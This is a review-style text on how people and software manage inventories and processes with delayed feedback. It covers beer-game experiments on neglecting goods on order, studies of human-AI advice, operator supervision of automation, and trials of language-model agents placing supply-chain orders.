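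In a made-up example, a factory has 12 cases in stock, with 4 arriving and 4 leaving each week. From week 1, the distributor orders 8 a week. One player orders 8 cases each week to cover demand, adds any shortfall in stock below 12 or subtracts any excess, and ignores orders already placed. A second player follows the same rule for demand and stock but also counts the cases already on order before placing each new order. This player wants that count to be 16, two weeks' demand, and adds any shortfall to the new order or subtracts any excess.

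| Week | Stock, ignoring earlier orders | New order | Stock, counting earlier orders | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

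Both players run out in week 3, because nothing they order in week 1 can arrive before week 4. Over the first four weeks, the second player orders 12 cases more than demand, which exactly replaces the lost stock. The first player orders 32 more, because each week they order again to cover a shortage that earlier orders will fix. If the first player never changes the rule, their stock then swings between a backlog of 4 and a surplus of 40 every eleven weeks, even though the distributor always orders 8.

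If this player were a wholesaler, the distributor would receive orders ranging from 0 to 24 cases and might overreact in turn, which is how the bullwhip effect builds up along the chain.

### What players get wrong

Sterman collected 48 games over four years for *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The players were MIT students and business executives, and each bet $1 that their team would have the lowest costs. Sterman kept the 11 games (44 players) with reasonably accurate records. Games with the highest costs were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the sample probably overstates slightly how well the players did.

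Customers ordered 4 cases a week at first and 8 from week 5 on. The average team spent $2,028 over about 36 weeks. A team using a simple ordering rule in all four positions, with no more information than the players had, would have spent $204. Sterman found the rule's best settings by simulating this same game, so the benchmark has some benefit of hindsight, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. Orders at the factory peaked at 32 cases on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailer's orders.

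Sterman then estimated how each player decided what to order, using the formula

order = max{0, expected demand + α(*S*′ − stock − β × goods on order)}.

Here *S*′ is the player's target, α is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and β is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account. In the example above, both players have α = 1, but β is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. On average, the formula explained 71% of the variation in orders. Average α was 0.26 and average β was 0.34, whereas costs were lowest with both equal to 1. Only five of the 44 players took account of more than two thirds of the goods on order.

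Two of the factories show how much β matters. The player at one ignored goods on order (β = 0) and corrected 65% of any shortfall each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, this player's orders rose to 50, and stock later reached 69 cases. The player at the other counted everything on order (β = 1), and that factory's orders varied less than the distributor's, even though the distributor's rose to 50.

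Sterman also replaced the players with a computer that applied their estimated rules consistently from week to week. This lowered costs by about 5%, or roughly $100 of the $1,800 gap between the players and the benchmark. Automating the players' own policies would therefore have saved little. Nearly all of the possible savings required a better policy, which an advisory system could in principle recommend. The players placed only one order each week, so they also had time to consider a recommendation.

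Players might not have believed a recommendation to order moderately, however. After the game, most of them drew customer demand as a large wave, although it had risen only once and then stayed constant. They blamed the customers for swings that their own team had caused. A player who thinks that customers have become erratic has an apparent reason to override such a recommendation.

### When demand is known

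The bullwhip effect also has causes that don't involve human error. Companies order in batches, stock up when prices are low, inflate their orders when a supplier rations goods, and revise their forecasts as demand changes. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue designed a version of the beer game that removed all four. They told the 44 players, undergraduates at the University of Minnesota, that any demand from 0 to 8 cases was equally likely each week, and left this written on the board throughout. Each player earned $5 plus up to $20 depending on the team's costs.

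In this version of the game, the best policy is for players to bring stock to a suitable level and then order what their customer has just ordered, so that orders vary equally at every stage. Instead, the average variance of orders rose from 10.7 at the retailer to 58.0 at the factory. Each extra case in stock or already on order should have reduced a player's next order by one case. Players actually reduced their orders by an average of 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock and 0.03 for each extra case on order. All 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to stock.

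Croson and Donohue ran a second experiment with another 44 students, who could see a chart of everyone's stock and backlog. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Of the 44 players, 42 still gave too little weight to goods on order. The researchers infer that players higher up the chain used the chart to anticipate their customers' orders, which partly offset this bias.

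The statistical evidence for the overall improvement is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.028 suggests. The test statistic gives that value in a one-sided test, but about 0.055 in a two-sided test. The test also treats the 44 players as independent, although they played in 11 teams and reacted to one another's orders. However, several research groups later repeated this experiment and nine others at different sites, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports that their results were in line with the originals.

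At a referee's suggestion, Croson and Donohue argue that the persistence of the bias supports automated ordering. But neither experiment gave players automated or recommended orders, so the results are equally good evidence for an advisory system that subtracts goods already on order and shows the player the result.

### Delay and the strength of feedback

Players in the beer game face delays, other people's reactions and limited information all at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm the delay does by itself. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, separated some of these influences. Each player in a computer game tried to control a stock, but the player's actions also affected the disturbance pushing the stock off target. Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect.

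A stronger side effect worsened control whether it amplified the disturbance or reduced it. Diehl did not detect an effect of the delay's length. These were early results from a continuing study and don't rule out such an effect, but they suggest that a long wait may not be the main difficulty. A player who knows that an order takes six weeks can allow for it, whereas a player whose own orders change future demand has to work out which changes those orders caused.

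Paich and Sterman (1993), in *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, varied the strength of feedback in a simulated market for a new product. Players performed poorly relative to what was possible, and much worse when the feedback was complex. Their results improved on average with repeated play, but experience did not reduce the harm from complexity.

### Better displays

Experiments have had mixed results on whether better displays help people control delayed systems, as they should if poor control comes from a lack of information. Croson and Donohue cite *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (Diehl and Sterman, 1995) as one of two earlier studies in which additional information did not correct the neglect of goods on order. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), players' explanations showed that they knew what made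 the task complex, but they could not deal with that complexity effectively under either of two display formats. *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of this research, calls most interface features "still controversial" as decision aids.

Showing people less information can help them when they are new to a task. In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez had people play the distributor in a supply chain while a computer played the other three roles. Twenty players could see information about the whole chain, and another 20 saw only the few figures relevant to their own orders. In the first full game, the players with more information spent $372 on average, while those with less spent $218. By the eleventh game, the two groups' costs were almost the same ($153 and $157).

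This doesn't necessarily conflict with Croson and Donohue's finding that shared stock data helped. The computer players in Fu and Gonzalez's game simply passed on the demand they received, so seeing their stock was of little use. With human players, a distributor could use a chart of their stock to anticipate a large order.

### Practice and frequent feedback

Fu and Gonzalez's players also improved with practice. In the group with the full display, average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $91 in the twentieth. The researchers asked half of the players to think aloud. In the first game, these players talked mostly about current demand and their own stock. By the twentieth, they mentioned goods on order about three times as often and regularly planned ahead. People can therefore learn to stop neglecting goods on order, at least in this game.

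However, it took them 1,040 weekly decisions. A buyer who ordered one product once a week would need twenty years to get that much practice, although a buyer with many products would see more cases at once. Demand also followed nearly the same pattern in every game, with the changes shifted by at most two weeks. Some of the improvement may have come from learning that pattern, which would not help in a market that behaved differently.

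A simulator can provide this practice quickly, since players see a year's results within minutes. It is less clear whether people should also see results more often on the job. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (Protte, Fahr and Quevedo, 2020) concludes that frequent feedback can make decisions worse. Participants piloted a simulated drone over ten road junctions and could fly up to eight rounds at each one, taking a photo per round. The combined picture of a junction started at 25 points. A successful second photo added 25, the next success added 20, the one after that added 10, and each later one added 5. Pilots had to decide when to stop, weighing these shrinking gains against the risk of continuing.

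Some pilots received feedback on their results and others did not. Many flew too long and many stopped too soon, even with immediate feedback. Some also showed the "hot hand" fallacy, the belief that a run of successes makes the next success more likely, although each photo's success in this task was independent of the earlier ones.

The finding applies only partly to operations with delays. Feedback in the drone task was immediate, and a run of good or bad luck did not make more of the same likelier. In the beer game, a sudden fall in stock often contains useful information, even if players misread it. The drone experiment is better evidence about operators who watch a noisy measurement and react to every change. Showing these operators the measurement more often may just give them more chances to react to noise.

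### Giving players a recommendation

Few experiments give players a recommended action in a task with delays. The nearest example is Bois's *Decision Support Within Complex Systems*, which condenses a 2002 dissertation. Bois used the computer game STRATEGEM-2, in which a player manages the sector of an economy that makes machinery. Every two simulated years, the player decides how much new machinery the sector should order for itself, making 35 decisions over the 70-year game.

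In year four, orders from the rest of the economy rise from 450 units per period to 500 and stay there. A tenth of the machinery wears out each period, so the sector eventually needs a capacity of about 555 units to meet the new demand and replace its own worn-out machinery. Building that capacity takes time, and the machinery on order adds to the backlog. Players see the backlog growing, order far too much and then stop ordering, and a new shortage develops as the machinery wears out.

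Bois describes two earlier attempts to help players, which had mixed results. In 1990 Richardson and Rohrbaugh changed the display to make the important figures clearer, and half of the players improved while half did worse. Howie and colleagues redesigned the screen in 2000 and concluded that better presentation raised scores. They also tested players' understanding of the game and found large gaps both before and after play.

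Bois randomly assigned 150 volunteers to four groups. Each group received either the traditional instructions or a new on-screen tutorial, with or without a decision rule that specified which figures were important and how much weight to give each. The tutorial and the rule both improved performance significantly, although Bois warns that poor motivation among players can hide the benefit of such aids.

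This result is encouraging for advice, but the experiment tested a weak form of it. The players had to apply a general rule themselves, whereas an advisory system would calculate each order for them to accept or reject. Bois also had no group in which the rule was applied automatically, so the experiment compares H with something close to HA but not with A. It also does not measure adherence to specific recommendations, because the players received none.

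The factory example above suggests that players would find a sound recommendation hardest to follow when ignoring it would do the most harm, because that is when it looks most like a mistake. By week 3, a player who has followed the sound rule has an empty warehouse and a recommendation to order only 8 cases. Under the other player's rule, the order would be 20.

Following the advice only partly would still help in this example. If the first player orders the average of what the sound rule recommends and 8 plus the visible shortage, stock peaks at 19 cases instead of 32, ignoring rounding, and the swings die out. Half-followed advice could do harm when settings are coupled, but here it amounts to counting half of the goods on order. The calculation assumes steady demand and a player who compromises every week, and nobody knows whether real players would do that.

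### Students and trained operators

Many participants in these experiments were students, so the results may not fully apply to people who do such work for a living. Sterman's players included senior executives from a computer firm, however, so the problem isn't confined to students. Croson and Donohue also ran an informal version of their first experiment with 20 logistics professionals and discarded one team of four for collusion. Of the remaining 16 players, 15 gave too little weight to goods on order. The bullwhip effect was smaller, though, with the variance of orders at the factory about 2.3 times that at the retailer, compared with 5.4 times among the students.

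That difference might be due to professional experience, but many of these players already knew the game and had come to learn how to run it. They also played without pay. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses student teams as a benchmark for AI agents, and cites this experiment and two others as evidence that students and managers get comparable results in the beer game.

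Such comparisons show how managers perform in an unfamiliar game, not how an operator performs after years with the same plant or product, with proper records and time to think. Sterman himself doubts that individual managers forget what they have on order. He suggests that this neglect is more likely in markets where each firm can't see what its competitors have ordered or are building. US industrial production from 1947 to 1987 fluctuated more for materials than for consumer goods (a standard deviation of 10.0% around the trend, against 6.2%), which is consistent with the game, but batch ordering and price changes could produce the same pattern.

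The games are probably a fair guide to how people handle unfamiliar situations, such as a product launch or a sudden change in demand, but they are a poor guide to routine work. Fu and Gonzalez's players cut their costs by three quarters with practice, so an experienced buyer probably loses much less than the tenfold gap in Sterman's experiment suggests. That leaves less room for an advisory or autonomous system to improve results.

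## Laboratory experiments on advice and on supervising automation

Hardly anyone in the games with delayed results received a specific recommendation to accept or reject. People do receive one in many other experiments, though mostly in simpler tasks. These experiments suggest that advice improves people's performance, but that they often still do worse than good software working alone. Research on people who supervise automation, however, gives a reason to keep them involved in the work, because they tend to be poorly prepared when they suddenly have to take over.

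### People with advice compared with software alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured a person alone (H), an AI system alone (A) and the two together (HA), the three arms needed to calculate the captured share. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons.

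Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from different tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI by 0.54 but better than people alone by 0.74.

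These last two figures allow a rough estimate of the captured share. If people with advice were 0.74 above people alone and 0.54 below the AI, the whole gap was about 1.28, and advice captured 0.74/1.28, or 58%, of it. The estimate falls to 47% if both figures are taken from the pessimistic ends of their confidence intervals, and rises to 70% if both are taken from the optimistic ends. It is rough because each figure averages over many tasks and the standard deviations behind them may differ. It may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish experiments in which advice had helped people, and did not correct for this.

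### Knowing when to disagree

In one of the pooled experiments, people did different tasks using the same screen and an equally accurate AI system. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. Advice therefore closed 14 of the 18 percentage points between people alone and the AI, or 78% of the gap. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

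The difference comes from the overrides. For every hundred hotel reviews, participants' overrides introduced four more errors than they corrected. For every hundred birds, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. A good override gains as much here as a bad one loses, so overriding raises the score only when more than half of the overrides that change it are good, as was the case with birds but not with hotel reviews.

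Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that only people who are good at a task can tell when the software is wrong. If they are right, staff are probably least able to judge an advisory system's recommendations when the system is better than they are at the task, which is also when their organisation has most reason to buy it.

People under-rely on advice when they reject good advice, and over-rely on it when they accept bad advice, often without looking for further information. The usual remedies are to show how confident the software is or to explain its recommendation, but neither made a significant difference across the pooled experiments. The analysis mostly compares different experiments with one another, so a good explanation might still help in a particular task. Even so, the result makes it less likely that a better display would close most of the gap.

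Dividing the task between the person and the AI might help more than advice does. In over 95% of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is closer to exception review (AE) than to advice. In those experiments, the combination beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be a loss.

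### How far the average carries

About 85% of the comparisons came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. In these tasks, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. This advantage is based on 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

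Running a plant or a warehouse is not much like either kind of experiment, because each decision changes the conditions for the next and its result may arrive late. The correct label for a picture, by contrast, exists before anyone answers, so the result could be available at once. The pooled estimate is therefore weak evidence about delayed feedback or coupled settings. Advice would capture less than 58% of the gain if those conditions make recommendations harder to judge, and more if the operator's private information matters more in a real plant than in a set of pictures.

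The results also varied so much that the average is a poor forecast for any single task. Almost all of the variation (97.7%) reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Average accuracy can also hide the few errors that matter most in a dangerous process. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile, even if it lowers average performance, when that person prevents a few very expensive errors.

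The AI systems in these experiments date from mid-2023 or earlier. If software has since overtaken people at more tasks, there will be more tasks at which a person and software together do worse than the software alone.

### Advice in a simulated control room

In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues in Turin and Dublin tested advice in a task much more like running a plant. Their 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The researchers divided them into four equal groups. The first had procedures on paper and an unsorted list of alarms. The second had alarms sorted by importance, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus recommendations from an AI system.

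The fairest test of the advice compares the last group (HA) with the people who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI (H). The researchers published several papers on this experiment, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

The AI system in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) used a probabilistic model of the plant to forecast events one minute at a time for the next ten minutes. It identified the likely fault, calculated the expected value of each possible action and recommended the best. If it recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour, a separate learning program proposed an exact value, such as 5.6. Participants saw that value only if it fell within the range. They made every change by hand.

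After an hour of training, each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow manually. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed. The participant had to switch on the backup and, because it took two minutes to start, slow the pump to keep the pressure from falling too far. In the hardest, a temperature control failed and set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating until a colleague fixed it on site.

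| Fault | Reaction time without AI | Reaction time with AI | Estimated chance of success without AI | Estimated chance of success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 s | 107 s | 96–99% | 97–98% |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 s | 63 s | 86–87% | 89–91% |
| Temperature control, with alarm flood | 190 s | 117 s | 36–43% | 31–45% |

The reaction times come from Mietkiewicz and colleagues and measure how long participants took to switch the relevant control to manual. The difference was statistically significant for the first two faults but not for the alarm flood. The chances of success come from Amazu and colleagues, who fitted two statistical models to the results. The models give opposite results on whether the AI helped or hurt in the alarm flood, and error rates, compared directly, did not differ significantly for any of the faults.

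Advice helped most with the nitrogen supply, where participants had to combine two actions and wait for one of them to take effect. Participants with the AI switched to the backup after an average of 155 seconds, compared with 361 seconds for those without it, and had fewer serious consequences in the tank. This is evidence against a simple version of the claim that advice fails when settings are coupled and results are delayed. However, the delay was only two minutes, and the software presented the two actions as parts of one procedure.

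Amazu and colleagues looked for predictors of failure and found no discernible connection with reaction time. The number of alarms and the type of fault predicted failure best. A company that tested an advisory system by timing its operators could therefore record faster reactions without any reduction in accidents.

In the alarm flood, sorting the alarms by importance may have helped more than the AI did. People with sorted alarms and paper procedures made significantly fewer errors than people with the unsorted list, but this was one of 31 tests between the two groups, and one or two of those would probably look significant by chance. In one of the two models, the estimated chance of success was 52% with sorted alarms, 22% with the unsorted list and 31% with AI. In the other model, the AI group had the highest chance, at 45%.

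An older experiment gave a clearer result in favour of advice. Hsieh and colleagues had 32 graduate students use a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear power plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25%, according to the summary in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024). Identifying the right procedure is a narrower task than carrying it out while the plant changes, which may explain the clearer result. Neither experiment included a group in which software acted on its own.

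### Why people left the advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures and that some turned to the AI's recommendations only when time was short. Several did not notice a recommendation at first, and others skipped a crucial step. When the procedure and the AI seemed to conflict, participants tended to stop using the AI.

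A better design could fix many of these problems, so they support only the weak claim. Participants who were unsure what their actions had done also often concluded that the actions weren't working, abandoned the recommended course and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. Some procedures didn't specify how long to wait after a change, and participants were tempted to act again immediately. This resembles the delayed-feedback problem in the beer game, where a player orders again because the first order hasn't arrived. An advisory system might reduce the problem by showing when each action should take effect, but the experiment did not test that.

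The alarm flood scenario comes closer to supporting the strong claim. Abbas and colleagues show that the recommended cooling temperature rose and fell continuously, so participants who wanted to follow it had to keep entering new values while dealing with other alarms. Participants with AI were less accurate and reported a higher workload in this scenario than with simpler faults. Abbas and colleagues conclude that when people can't follow recommendations closely enough, it may be better either to let the software act or to leave the problem to the operator.

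In simulated runs, the same software brought the plant back to normal without a person. That suggests the advice was sound but hard to carry out by hand. But the researchers had trained the software for these particular faults, and the simulated runs left out the other alarms and interruptions that participants faced, so the comparison is not fair. Abbas and colleagues suggest building the operator's reaction time into the software's calculations. The software might then recommend steadier settings that a person could follow, at some loss of precision.

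They also propose having the software ask to take over when it predicts that the operator is about to fail. A model trained on the plant's data and the participants' actions predicted failure in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy. The study had fewer than 50 participants, so the model needs to be tested on new people before anyone relies on it. The operator would still have to confirm the handover, which adds a task when they are already close to failing.

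### Advice and awareness

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Mietkiewicz and colleagues asked participants to rate their own situation awareness after each fault, and the ratings did not differ between people with and without AI. The researchers also tested participants' awareness by questioning them while they worked, and those with AI scored significantly lower on these questions. The AI reduced participants' frustration but did not significantly change their overall workload.

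The interpretation is less certain than the statistics, because Abbas and colleagues state in their abstract that the AI increased awareness but in their discussion that people with AI were less aware. If the lower scores are right, they fit the eye-tracking recordings, in which people with AI looked more at the recommendations and less at the procedures. They may have felt they understood the plant while knowing less about it.

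An advisory system does not necessarily keep its operators fully involved. An operator who approves one recommendation after another might gradually stop following the process, and would then be less able to spot a recommendation they should reject because of information the system lacks.

### The operator as supervisor

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about process control, is the classic account of what happens when a person only supervises. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

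Monitoring automation and taking over when it fails are both hard. People can't watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. They also can't easily check a system that considers more information than they can, or works faster, which is often why the company installed it. Taking over requires skills that decline without use, at a time when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so a system that rarely fails may need the most spending on training.

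Bainbridge's argument bears closely on delayed feedback. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level with few changes, whereas inexperienced operators make it swing around the target. An expert who has supervised automation for years may have become more like an inexperienced operator. A person who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing, and a supervisor called in by an alarm has had no time beforehand to learn this. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

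*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested part of this argument. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey, some by hand and others with an expert system. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, acted after the participant agreed, acted unless the participant objected, or acted on its own. The experiment covered H, HA and A, which few others do. The researchers then made the expert system fail and had everyone decide by hand.

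People who had relied on the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. They had noticed the relevant facts but understood them less well. Participants who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively solving a problem to passively watching a solution. The experiment was too short to show the gradual loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

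Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 automation experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, though less clearly, but situation awareness and performance after the automation failed got worse. These harms were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

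That boundary matters for the choice between advice and autonomy because an advisory system already chooses the action. If Onnasch and colleagues are right, operators may lose much of their awareness when an organisation introduces recommendations, and moving from there to automatic execution may reduce awareness less than moving straight from manual work would. Sorting alarms, by contrast, is on the safer side of the boundary.

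The boundary is a pattern from a small number of experiments, many of which used artificial tasks. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professional nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it. Trained operators who work in teams and practise regularly may be less vulnerable than students who have just learned a task.

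### Weighing routine gains against bad takeovers

Suppose automatic execution saves *r* a year more than advice in routine operation. The operator has to take over *n* times a year, and each takeover costs *d* more than it would have if the operator had been approving every action. Automatic execution is then worthwhile if

*r* > *nd*.

For example, if the routine saving is 700 a year and each takeover adds an extra loss of 300, the net result is a gain of 100 with two takeovers a year but a loss of 200 with three.

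Improving the software lowers *n*, but it may raise *d* because the operator gets less practice. If takeovers fall from ten a year to one while the extra loss from each rises from 50 to 400, the yearly loss falls from 500 to 400. If the extra loss rises to 600 instead, bad takeovers do more harm under the more reliable system. None of these experiments measured *r*, *n* and *d* for the same operation, and real failures, though instructive, rarely have a comparison group.

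An organisation can also keep *d* low by giving operators regular practice. Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. Running a plant manually for 5% of the time would sacrifice roughly 5% of the gain from automatic execution. Simulator practice avoids that loss, but it can't prepare operators for a fault that nobody has thought of.

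A supervisor who takes over a slow operation usually has time to study the situation before acting, which should make takeovers less dangerous than in a control room. But earlier actions may not have taken effect yet. In the factory example from the beer game, a supervisor who took over from sound software in week 3 would find an empty warehouse and might order 20 cases instead of 8. A list of outstanding orders at the handover would prevent that mistake if the supervisor knew to subtract them from the new order.

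## Simulated operations run by AI agents

In the laboratory experiments, people placed the orders and dealt with the faults. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of work to large language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, and let them act without human approval. A simulator makes this safe to try and can repeat exactly the same conditions many times, which no real warehouse or plant can do.

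### Language models in the beer game

Long and colleagues put a separate copy of a language model in each of the four beer-game roles. Every week, each copy received a short description of its own stock, backlog, last delivery and incoming order, and returned the number of cases to order, which a program then placed as an order. Each case cost the usual $0.50 in stock or $1 in backlog.

The researchers ran each set-up 30 times and compared its average cost with that of 12 student teams at Georgia Tech, with more than 100 students in all. Some teams played for 20 weeks and others for 25. The headline comparisons use costs over 20 weeks and leave out one team that spent $208,920, about 24 times as much as the next worst, so the benchmark is the average of the other 11 teams.

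| Players | Average cost, untuned | Compared with students | Average cost, best set-up | Compared with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student teams | $3,207 | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $11,743 | +266% | | |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | +121% | $2,171 | −32% |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −33% | $1,596 | −50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | −35% | $1,063 | −67% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | $728 | −77% | $652 | −80% |

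The paper's first version reported a largest reduction of 67%. A later version raised this to 80%, although its abstract still gives 67%. The 80% figure is for a small Qwen model, listed as Qwen2.5 3B in the cost table and as Qwen-3 4B elsewhere, so it is unclear whether these are one model or two.

The best set-ups can't be compared fairly with the students. For the last three models in the table, these set-ups included a central program that told all four agents what customers had ordered that week, and a budget that limited each agent's spending. The students had neither, so the untuned results are a closer comparison.

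Those results also look less impressive next to the median team, which spent $1,735. Four of the 11 teams spent more than $4,700 each, which pulled up the average. Untuned GPT-5 mini's costs were therefore a third below the team average but higher than those of seven teams. The untuned Qwen model is the exception, with a lower average cost than all but one team.

No student saw an agent's recommendation, and nobody reviewed an agent's order. The experiment therefore compares only A with H and does not estimate how much of the gain advice would achieve.

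A language model may not be the best software for placing orders. Sterman's simple ordering rule incurred $204 in costs over 36 weeks, with the same charges per case. His game may have differed in its delays and starting stock, but the difference in cost is large enough to suggest that a company should try a conventional rule before a language model.

Extra information did not always help the agents. A five-week history of demand with an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current week's demand alone. Figures on stock and goods on order, which people tend to neglect, helped little and often made the swings larger. GPT-4o mini's costs also fell by 44% when the researchers asked the agents to minimise a weighted average of backlog and holding costs instead of total costs. The researchers call the effect of this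 change on advanced models negligible, but in their results costs rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen.

### The agent bullwhip

Language models generate text partly at random, so an agent can place different orders in the same situation. Long and colleagues consider this variability, which average costs hide, the main obstacle to using these agents. Across 30 identical runs, the standard deviation of total cost was 42% of the average for GPT-5 mini and 46% for Llama 4 Maverick.

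The researchers call the growth of such differences the "agent bullwhip". If *q*ₖ,ₜ is the order that stage *k* of the chain places in week *t*, let σ²ₖ,ₜ be the variance of that order across repeated runs with the same customer demand. There is an agent bullwhip if this variance grows up the chain or over time:

σ²ₖ,ₜ > σ²ₖ₋₁,ₜ or σ²ₖ,ₜ₊₁ > σ²ₖ,ₜ.

The agent bullwhip is the growth, from one supply chain stage to the next, in how much the same week's order varies between runs, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation from week to week within one run. Suppose that in week 15 of four identical runs the retailer orders 7, 8, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8 and 12. The variances are 0.5 and 8, so the variance between runs grows sixteenfold from retailer to wholesaler.

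In 30 runs with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 barely differed between runs, but the differences grew at each stage towards the factory, and also over time at a single stage. An agent that orders slightly too much in one run has a different stock level the next week, which leads to a different order, so the runs diverge. They diverged even when customers bought four cases every week.

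A mathematical model in the same paper shows how small inconsistencies can grow this much. Each agent forecasts its customer's orders, giving weight λ to the latest one, and multiplies the forecast by θ to get a target for its stock and goods on order together. The target also contains a random error with variance σ² each week. With customer demand fixed, the variance of orders at stage *k* is then at least

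2σ²(1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), where Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ).

If θ = 3, a common choice for a two-week lead time, and λ = 0.2, then Γ = 2.6. The variance is 2σ² at the retailer and at least 56σ² at the factory.

This calculation also applies to people, who would cause the same growth if they ordered inconsistently. The student teams' costs varied more than the agents' did, with a standard deviation of about 93% of their average. But the students differed in ability, so this variation doesn't show how much one team's costs would vary if it played the same game repeatedly without learning.

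### Votes, budgets and training

A common remedy for an inconsistent language model is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, but the runs still diverged widely and extreme orders still occurred.

The paper's mathematical model doesn't fully account for this failure. In the model, the variance at every stage is proportional to σ², so voting that removed 90% of the random error would also remove 90% of the variance at the factory. The paper's other explanation, that the agents lack a sound ordering policy, is more convincing. If a language model usually overreacts to a backlog, the most frequent of 100 answers will also be an overreaction, and a small difference in backlog between two runs will still become a large difference in orders.

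A budget works better because it blocks the extreme orders directly. In the 20-week game, it lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen, which had less room to improve. The budget is a guardrail, and the agents still acted without approval.

The researchers also trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for lower costs. The model played batches of games with randomly generated demand. After each batch, the training program compared the costs that followed each decision with those that followed the same role's decision in the same week of the other games. It then made the decisions followed by lower costs more likely. All four roles shared one model during training, but afterwards each copy again saw only its own part of the chain.

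| Set-up, 25-week game | Average cost | Standard deviation as share of average | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
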